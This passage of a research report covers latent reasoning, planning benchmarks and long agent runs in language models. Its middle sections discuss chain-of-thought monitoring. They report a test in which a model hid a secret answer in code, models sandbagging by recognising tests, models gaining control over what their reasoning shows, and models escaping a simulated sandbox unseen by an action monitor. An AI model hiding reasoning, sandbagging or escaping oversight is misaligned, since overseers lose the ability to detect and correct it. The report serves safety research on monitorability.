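Suppressing one part at a time had the effects this account predicts. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, and the model still named a capital, but another state's. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it answered with something that wasn't a capital. Besides the swap to California that produced "Sacramento", they tried swapping in places that aren't US states. These swaps sometimes needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because the features for those places fit less naturally into a circuit that normally handles states.

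The model also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that doesn't go through Texas, so a correct answer alone doesn't prove that it made two hops. Even two hops aren't a plan, because the model doesn't choose Texas in order to reach Austin.

### When the first answer arrives too late

Models often store both facts needed to answer a two-step question but still fail to combine them. One possible reason, proposed in *Hopping Too Late* (2024), is that the first answer appears in a layer too deep for the second lookup.

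Suppose a model recalls state capitals in layers 15 to 25. If it has identified the state as Texas by layer 12, those layers can retrieve Austin. But if the question asks for the capital of the state where Lyndon Johnson was born, and the model doesn't identify that state as Texas until layer 30, the layers that recall capitals have already run. The model can then use them only by writing "Texas" first. A looped model could in principle retrieve the capital on its next pass through the same layers.

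Invented facts make a cleaner test than real ones, because a model can't have memorised the combination. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts. A model might learn from one text that Orla's manager is Tomas, and from another that Tomas was born in Lisbon. The models failed when asked directly for answers that combined two such facts, such as where Orla's manager was born. They could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was one they already knew. This fits the explanation based on layers, since nothing in the fine-tuning encourages a model to store the second fact in a later layer than the first.

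At the time, the failure looked like it might be fundamental. If a model can't combine two facts without writing, it presumably needs to write for most complicated tasks, and an overseer can read what it writes.

Small models often fail at two-hop questions even when the prompt contains all the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test of seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three state that someone was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last asks for a year. Guessing scores 33%. After training on a trillion tokens, transformers with 8 billion parameters scored about 50%, and most of that gain over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of background text were added to the prompt.

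### Two and three hops in newer models

Much larger models have made clear progress with facts they learned in pretraining. One set of test questions chains facts that rarely appear side by side, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. A model that always gave the most common answer would score under 5%.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
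|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 60% | 34% |

In one of the three-hop questions it answered correctly, Gemini 3 Pro had to name the state flower of the US state whose number in order of joining the union equals Pushkin's age at death. It had to recall that Pushkin died at 37, that Nebraska was the 37th state, and that Nebraska's state flower is the goldenrod. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

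The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. The test counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

Accuracy depends on what the prompt contains as well as on the number of hops. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 on these questions. But when the prompt included a table of the possible facts for each hop and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered all the two- and three-hop questions correctly and over 75% of the four-hop ones. Lookups in the prompt may be easier to chain than recall from the weights, because attention heads in many layers can match text, while a fact in the weights may be available only in certain layers.

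GPT-6 Astra made no mistakes on a test of chained lookups with up to ten hops, where GPT-5.5 had scored 63%. GPT-5.4 managed only seven steps on star graphs, although the tasks differ. No comparable figures exist for Astra on remembered facts.

### Measuring hidden reasoning in minutes

Counting hops works only for tasks that are chains. To compare models across many kinds of task, researchers estimate a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. For hidden reasoning, they make the model answer immediately. They then fit a curve to its successes and failures:

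chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

The horizon, h, can make a model seem more capable than it is. In one fit for Astra, h was about 19 minutes and k was about 0.55. That k makes the curve so shallow that the model reaches 80% reliability only on tasks that take a person a minute and a half or less.

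Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, applied this method to easy competition problems. He put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 3.5 minutes and found that horizons had been doubling every nine months. The human times were Opus 4.5's estimates of how long each problem would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, an American school maths competition.

*Think Fast*, published in June 2026, extended the approach to more than 30 benchmarks, including science questions, logic puzzles, coding and sabotage detection. It found that frontier models could solve half of the tasks that take people just over three minutes, and that this time horizon was doubling roughly once a year. For GPT-5.5, the estimate was 3.0 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

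The projections in *Think Fast* cover a wide range, and modest differences in the doubling time can produce such a range. Starting from three minutes, four years of growth gives 48 minutes if the time doubles every year, about two hours if it doubles every nine months, and 19 minutes if it doubles every 18 months. The starting point is also uncertain, as the interval for GPT-5.5 shows.

### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

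Three months later, Astra exceeded the trend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran before the model's release. Astra's horizon on competition maths was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is about three doublings, which would take three years at the rate *Think Fast* found. AISI noted that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the figure. A later AISI report puts Astra at about 40 minutes and every model AISI had tested earlier at six minutes or less, according to Ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news story.

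Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks in the *Think Fast* suite, and when success hardly drops, a fitted curve can't reliably show the task length at which Astra's success rate would fall to half. Fitting a curve to the tasks with short answers gives 2.5 hours, but the confidence interval has no upper limit. Leaving out the benchmarks where Astra scored near the maximum gives 9 minutes, which is probably too low. Adding ten hypothetical benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming Astra would score zero on all of them, gives 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour.

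That last assumption is doubtful. On the real data, Astra's success falls so slowly with length that it might well solve some tasks of two hours or more. A more cautious reading is that Astra's abilities are too uneven for a single horizon to describe. Its horizon was about 24 minutes on competition maths, but about a minute and a half on sudoku and 15 seconds on KenKen, another number puzzle. Such puzzles usually require trying a possibility, following its consequences and backtracking if it fails. Maths problems may more often have a direct route that a well-trained model can recognise.

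### Filler tokens

A model that isn't allowed to reason in writing can still be given filler tokens, which are extra tokens that carry no information about the problem, such as a count from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer. The model processes each filler token through all its layers, and later positions can use the results. The GPT-2-sized models that did better at multiplication with longer padding seem to have used the extra positions in this way.

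Filler tokens let a model do more work in parallel, but they don't add layers. To add Tesla's age at death to the atomic number of silicon, a model can look up the two numbers at different positions and then add them. But if the task is to name the element whose atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, the model has to find the age before it can look up the element. As this suggests, models are better at adding several remembered numbers than at doing the same number of lookups when each depends on the one before.

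*Let's Think Dot by Dot* showed that a model could learn to use filler on a narrow task with special training. Without such training, models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler, but later models improved with it. On about 900 fairly easy competition problems, counting to 300 raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%. Rows of dots, meaningless Latin text and repetitions of the problem worked about as well. Changing how the instructions described the filler made almost no difference, which is evidence against the explanation that the instructions simply encouraged the model to try harder.

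Filler helped more on two-hop questions, raising Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% and Opus 4's from 17% to 31%. This is consistent with the limit on depth. A model may have enough layers for two hops but fail to start the first one early enough, and extra positions could give it more chances to start in time.

*Think Fast*, by contrast, found that filler had a negligible effect for most models. The earlier gains came from the more capable models, on arithmetic and chained facts, so averaging over many models and tasks could hide them. Tests on Astra support this explanation. With 500 filler tokens, its score on competition maths rose by 12 percentage points, and 1,000 tokens gave no further gain. Its score on hard science questions rose by about 4 points. On a test of strategic reasoning with numerical answers, its score fell by 14 points with ten filler tokens.

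### The case for relying on written reasoning

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a common safeguard in which one AI model checks another's actions and written reasoning so that the monitored model can be stopped before it does harm. Reading the reasoning helps only if the monitored model writes down the part that would expose it.

The best argument that a model will write down its reasoning, at least for serious plans, is that its early layers can build on a conclusion from its last layers only if the model writes that conclusion down. Even if a model could do half an hour's worth of thinking in one forward pass, it couldn't secretly link ten passes into a five-hour plan. It could try to disguise its conclusions as innocent text, but that is a separate skill, which Astra seems to lack.

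In one test, OpenAI gave Astra a programming job and a secret maths problem, whose answer it had to hide in the code. The problems normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. It could solve them during the job, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time. OpenAI concludes that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that Astra can do without a chain of thought. It also argues that highly destructive actions are usually incriminating in themselves, whatever the model writes.

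People are slow at arithmetic and at remembering theorems, so a model may need few steps in sequence to solve a maths problem that takes a person many minutes. A long time horizon in maths therefore doesn't show that the model can do scheming that would take a person half an hour. Devising a way past unfamiliar safeguards may be more like sudoku, where Astra's horizon is much shorter.

### The case against

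The best counterargument is that some harmful behaviour needs very little thought. A model that wants to seem less capable than it is only has to recognise a test and give a wrong answer. OpenAI acknowledges that this can be hard to tell apart from an honest failure by looking at the model's actions alone. Written reasoning therefore matters most for detecting behaviour that the model may not need to reason about in writing. An agent on a long task could also make a new hidden decision at every step, and if each decision makes sense on its own, the model never has to connect them.

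In OpenAI's ordinary tests, where nobody asked Astra to hide anything, its chains of thought were shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty. As a result, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught less. Much of the difference disappeared when the two models wrote equally long chains, but Astra remained harder to monitor on two of the tests. OpenAI doesn't plan to let users switch Astra's reasoning off, but the model can still write very little with it on.

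Longer hidden reasoning also means that the written steps show a smaller share of the model's reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model that makes two hops per written step can reason twice as deeply in a text of the same length. An overseer reading that text would see only every other hop.

Models are getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described models' difficulty in doing this as reassuring. Six months later, AISI found that Astra obeyed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although this control weakened over longer stretches. Jeffrey Wang and colleagues at OpenAI report that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can both increase such control.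 OpenAI says Astra's control increased along with its ability to answer without written reasoning, so two safeguards, models' limited control over their reasoning and their need to write it down, may weaken at the same time.

Overseers who can't rely on a model's reasoning have to judge it by its actions, but they can miss things this way too. Ifeng reports an AISI test in which models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. These figures come from a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and exclude the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

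Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in AISI's full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Can developers slow the loss?

One proposal is to limit how much a model can compute between written tokens. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has worked out a way to measure this "opaque serial depth", which is roughly the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something people can read, such as a written token. More layers or loops increase it. Redwood wants companies to disclose how much hidden reasoning their designs allow.

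But a model's depth may be a poor guide to how much it can work out internally. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, depth alone can't account for most of the increase in Astra's horizon. Fortune reported that safety experts fear the looped design attributed to Astra, which reuses layers, makes models harder to oversee. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, objects that reusing layers doesn't in itself suppress written reasoning. It may let a model write fewer steps, but so does making the model larger. A limit on looping would then slow the growth of hidden reasoning but not stop it.

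Training can also encourage a model to write down more of the reasoning that matters. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a training stage that rewards chains of thought for being informative about the model's output. They tried it on three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning less revealing, and monitoring improved for all three. The reward doesn't involve a monitor, so it doesn't directly teach the model to fool one.

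This strengthens a model's tendency to write its reasoning down, which Korbak and colleagues considered less dependable than a need to do so. Such training can't restore the need once a model can do the task in its activations. How much that matters depends on which harmful tasks fall within the horizon, which can't be determined from a measurement based on maths problems. AISI didn't test whether Astra could use its hidden reasoning to get past a monitor, and it ran out of time to test the model as an agent before release.

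## How well do models plan when they write their reasoning out?

The best reasoning models can write valid plans of hundreds of steps, while models trained on correct answers alone learn to plan only about three to five steps ahead without writing out their reasoning. By early 2026, one of these reasoning models had solved more new planning-competition tasks than the leading specialised planning programs. Written plans still fail when a model loses its record of earlier steps or builds on a mistake in that record.

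### A long plan as many short lookups

Blocksworld, a classic planning problem, shows why writing out the reasoning helps. The task is to rearrange towers of blocks using four actions: pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block, or unstack it. The planner can hold only one block at a time and can't move a block that has another on top (*Search, Fail, Recover*, 2026).

Suppose there are three towers, listed here from top to bottom:

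- A, G, D, B
- F, C
- E, H

The goal is to put D on H. The shortest plan takes eight actions, two in each of these steps:

1. Unstack E from H and put it on the table.
2. Unstack A from G and put it on the table.
3. Unstack G from D and put it on the table.
4. Unstack D from B and stack it on H.

The model receives the towers as a shuffled list of facts, such as "H is on the table", "G is on D" and "A is on G". In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) point out that this task is a version of the star graph, with the table as the start node and each tower as a branch. To free D, the model has to find that G is on D, then that A is on G, then check whether anything is on A.

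If the model doesn't write its reasoning out, it has to chain these lookups within one forward pass. If it writes "G is on D" first, the next lookup can start from the written "G", so the number of layers no longer limits the length of the plan. Xu and colleagues' models solved 20-step graphs this way.

Writing also helps the model keep track of changes. Once the model has written that A is on the table, it can look up that line instead of working out A's position from all the earlier moves. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes the written text as an external memory. It cites evidence from "iteration heads", attention heads that help a model carry intermediate results from one written step to the next.

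### Which sentences do later steps depend on?

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 solutions to hard maths problems written by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. To measure how much a sentence mattered, the researchers had the model continue 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times with the model writing a replacement. They then compared the final answers, counting only replacements that differed in meaning from the original. Sentences that set out a plan or questioned an earlier step affected the answer more than those that did a calculation or recalled a fact.

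One problem asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and a leading zero doesn't count. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20. In its 13th sentence, it switched to converting the number to decimal, which eventually led to the right answer. Continuations that included this sentence were much more likely to be right. A simpler test, which interrupts the model and makes it answer at once, did not detect the sentence's importance because the model had not yet done the calculation.

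Bogdan and colleagues also found "receiver heads", attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. These heads attended most to sentences containing plans, doubts or checks of earlier work, and removing them reduced accuracy more than removing random heads. In a third test, they blocked all attention to one sentence and measured the effect on each later one. The results correlated only weakly with those from resampling (about 0.2). A sentence's position affects how much attention it receives, so the evidence from receiver heads is less reliable than the evidence from resampling.

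The logic a reader sees in a model's written reasoning may not match how the model uses that text. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped which steps follow from which in 1,260 solutions, using language models for most of the labelling. This map did not match the dependencies between sentences that Bogdan and colleagues' approach measures inside a model. The reasoning models also made many wrong steps that they never used to reach their final answers.

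Much of a model's written reasoning may come after it has settled on an answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off three open models after each sentence of their reasoning and made them answer. They used only problems where reasoning had helped. The models' confidence in their final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, on average nearer the middle of the reasoning than the end. Gemma 4 often reached this point after 13 to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43 to 68%.

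Scalena and colleagues then changed a fifth of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when the changes came after the jump, but in only 61% when they came before it. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the model still had its intact early reasoning in the first case but had no later reasoning to correct the errors in the second. Later reasoning may therefore be a useful check even when it doesn't change the answer.

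### From PlanBench to planning competitions

Early language models did badly on PlanBench, a set of planning tests that includes Blocksworld. According to Bohnet and colleagues, Valmeekam and colleagues concluded in 2023 that models relied on approximate retrieval and couldn't simulate how actions change a situation. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems are small, with at most five blocks and solutions of at most 16 steps (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, 2025).

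Some recent models have almost solved these tests. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on four sets of PlanBench tasks, including two that disguise the names of objects and actions. The smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% on its own, and its scores varied widely between the sets. It averaged 91.6% as part of a system of agents that uses a formal planning language.

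Corrêa and colleagues set much harder problems, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. They generated 360 new tasks of eight kinds from the 2023 International Planning Competition, and a program checked every plan. The models had no tools. The planning programs had 30 minutes per task on one processor core. The table shows how many tasks each solved:

| Model or program | Ordinary names | Names replaced with random strings |
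|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 competition | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 writes a long chain of thought before answering, while GPT-4.1 doesn't. Corrêa and colleagues think training for reasoning probably explains most of GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4.1, although the models differ in other ways too.

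Gemini 3.1 Pro's results with random names are evidence that it wasn't just recalling familiar plans. In its written reasoning, it often recognised four of the eight problems from their structure, so familiarity may have helped with those. On the four it never recognised, random names lowered its total only from 141 to 134.

A valid plan doesn't always require much search. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal arrangement. This always works, however many blocks there are, but it can take more moves than necessary. In Sokoban, a player has to think ahead because a box pushed into a corner can't come out again. Gemini solved 15 Sokoban tasks, while the program Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

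Finding the shortest plan is also harder than finding one that works. The detailed results in Bohnet and colleagues' paper are weaker than its abstract, which describes the plans as almost perfectly efficient. In one set of Blocksworld tests, Gemini 3 Pro had to build a single tower from up to 220 blocks, each starting in a different tower. It produced a valid plan about 58% of the time and the shortest possible plan 21% of the time. When each starting tower contained two of the needed blocks, it found the shortest plan 10% of the time, and its valid plans were typically 25 to 35% longer than necessary.

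### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player moves one disk at a time and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on this and similar puzzles and reported that their performance collapsed beyond a certain level of difficulty. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) notes that this happened even when the models had enough tokens left to continue.

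Critics objected that the test measured how much a model could write. The model had to list every move, and each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, from 127 with seven disks to 1,023 with ten and 32,767 with fifteen. At ten tokens per move, the fifteen-disk solution takes over 300,000 tokens. Critics also pointed out that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross under the puzzle's rules with a boat that holds three.

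As in state tracking, small errors also add up, which can make performance seem to collapse suddenly. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would solve the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks about 88% of the time, with ten disks 36% and with twelve disks 2%. These objections don't explain failures on short puzzles that do have a solution, but they make failures on the longest ones poor evidence about planning. The standard procedure for the Tower of Hanoi requires no search, so a long solution mainly tests whether a model can carry out the procedure without error.

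Later models have written correct plans longer than the ten-disk solution. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan for a different puzzle, Miconic, which involves taking passengers between floors in a lift.

### Can models follow 128 steps of logic?

In November 2026, Islam and colleagues tested 16 open models on chains of rules. A short example is "If X then Y. If Y then Z. X holds. Is Z true?" The actual tests used random labels and chains of up to 128 rules, with 20 problems at each length. Five of the six small reasoning models scored at least 95% on the longest chains, although one of those five had only three usable results. The sixth scored 70%.

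These scores don't prove that the models followed the chains, because the right answer was "True" every time. A model that always answered "True" would have scored 100%. All seven models without special training for reasoning did score 100%, although they could write at most 128 tokens, too few to spell out 128 steps.

Another part of the study suggests that some models did favour "True". Islam and colleagues added a statement that contradicted a middle step in a five-rule chain, and counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. Models without reasoning training usually answered "True" and scored almost zero, while the reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%. The instructions didn't tell models to answer "Indeterminate" when statements conflict, so some may have noticed the contradiction and interpreted the question differently. Including chains with a missing link would better test whether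 models follow every step.

### Long agent runs

An agent acts in an environment and uses what it observes to choose the next action. Its record therefore contains its own earlier choices, including the wrong ones.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on following a hidden chain of nodes by calling a tool that revealed only the next link. Seven of the nine always succeeded when the chain had two links. With 16 links, the best model succeeded 33% of the time and GPT-4o-mini succeeded 7% of the time. No model could plan the route in advance, so the test measures whether a model can keep to a simple task rather than how well it plans.

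In longer runs across Mittal's tests, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. The first error usually came about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it. In 21% of runs, an agent wrote something the software couldn't interpret as an action.

In three related tasks, such as keeping track of account balances, Mittal gave agents the same number of steps but removed part of their earlier history. Success then fell faster as the number of steps grew than it did with the full history, so the length of the text was not the main problem. The models included Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the success rates are poor evidence of how well current agents perform.

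Agents can also fail to use a goal when choosing their next action, even when the goal is still in their context window. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, describes a 2025 study of web agents whose success rates fell from 40–50% on short tasks to below 10% when the same tasks came within a longer history. The agents failed mostly because they lost track of the original objective and repeated unproductive actions, rather than because they couldn't find information.

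### What ARC-AGI-3 shows about set-ups

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives very different scores for the same model, depending on the software that connects it to the games.

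In the standard set-up, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. A second set-up uses the model developer's own memory features. For Astra, these keep its private reasoning from one action to the next and compress the history when it grows too long. The table compares the two at four levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | OpenAI's memory features |
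|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels, but the gap is large at every level. With effort set to "none", the model should have little private reasoning to keep, so part of the gain probably comes from a fuller record of the game itself.

A written plan can serve as memory. In one game, Astra wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to coloured mechanisms. It could then look up the next change instead of working out the whole sequence again.

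An earlier model gained from the same features. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With the new settings, the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra also suggest that these features help.

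ARC Prize argues that both set-ups are useful. The standard one tests every developer's model under the same conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. By November 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored above 97% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. These scores shouldn't be compared with Astra's 62.7%, because GPT-6's entry of 99.95% is close to Astra's result with OpenAI's memory features.

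### Recalling facts by writing

Written reasoning also helps models recall single facts they learned in training, even when there are no steps to plan. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues at Google and the Technion tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia (*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, 2026). They separated facts a model had not stored from facts it had stored but couldn't recall.

A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it, without any written reasoning, after reading the text that led up to it in the original article. It counted as known if the model could also answer questions about it in two wordings and in both directions. For example, the model had to answer both where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

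GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. When models designed for reasoning could write out their reasoning before answering, they recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. They recovered at most 20% of the facts they had not stored, which suggests that writing mostly helped them retrieve stored facts rather than guess. The benefit was largest for obscure facts and for questions that reversed the order of the original text.

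Part of the benefit of written reasoning comes from extra computation. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. But when the model had up to 100 tries at each question and needed only one right answer, it solved fewer questions with filler than with real reasoning.

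The content of the reasoning helps too, because a related fact can help the model recall the one it needs. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini answered wrongly without reasoning but correctly after listing the earlier kings. It also answered correctly when Gekhman and colleagues switched off its reasoning and gave it the same list with the answer removed, but filler of the same length didn't work.

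The model can also recall the related facts wrongly. On the first set of questions, it answered correctly 41.4% of the time when all the facts it wrote down were correct, and 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Harder questions account for part of this difference, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question.
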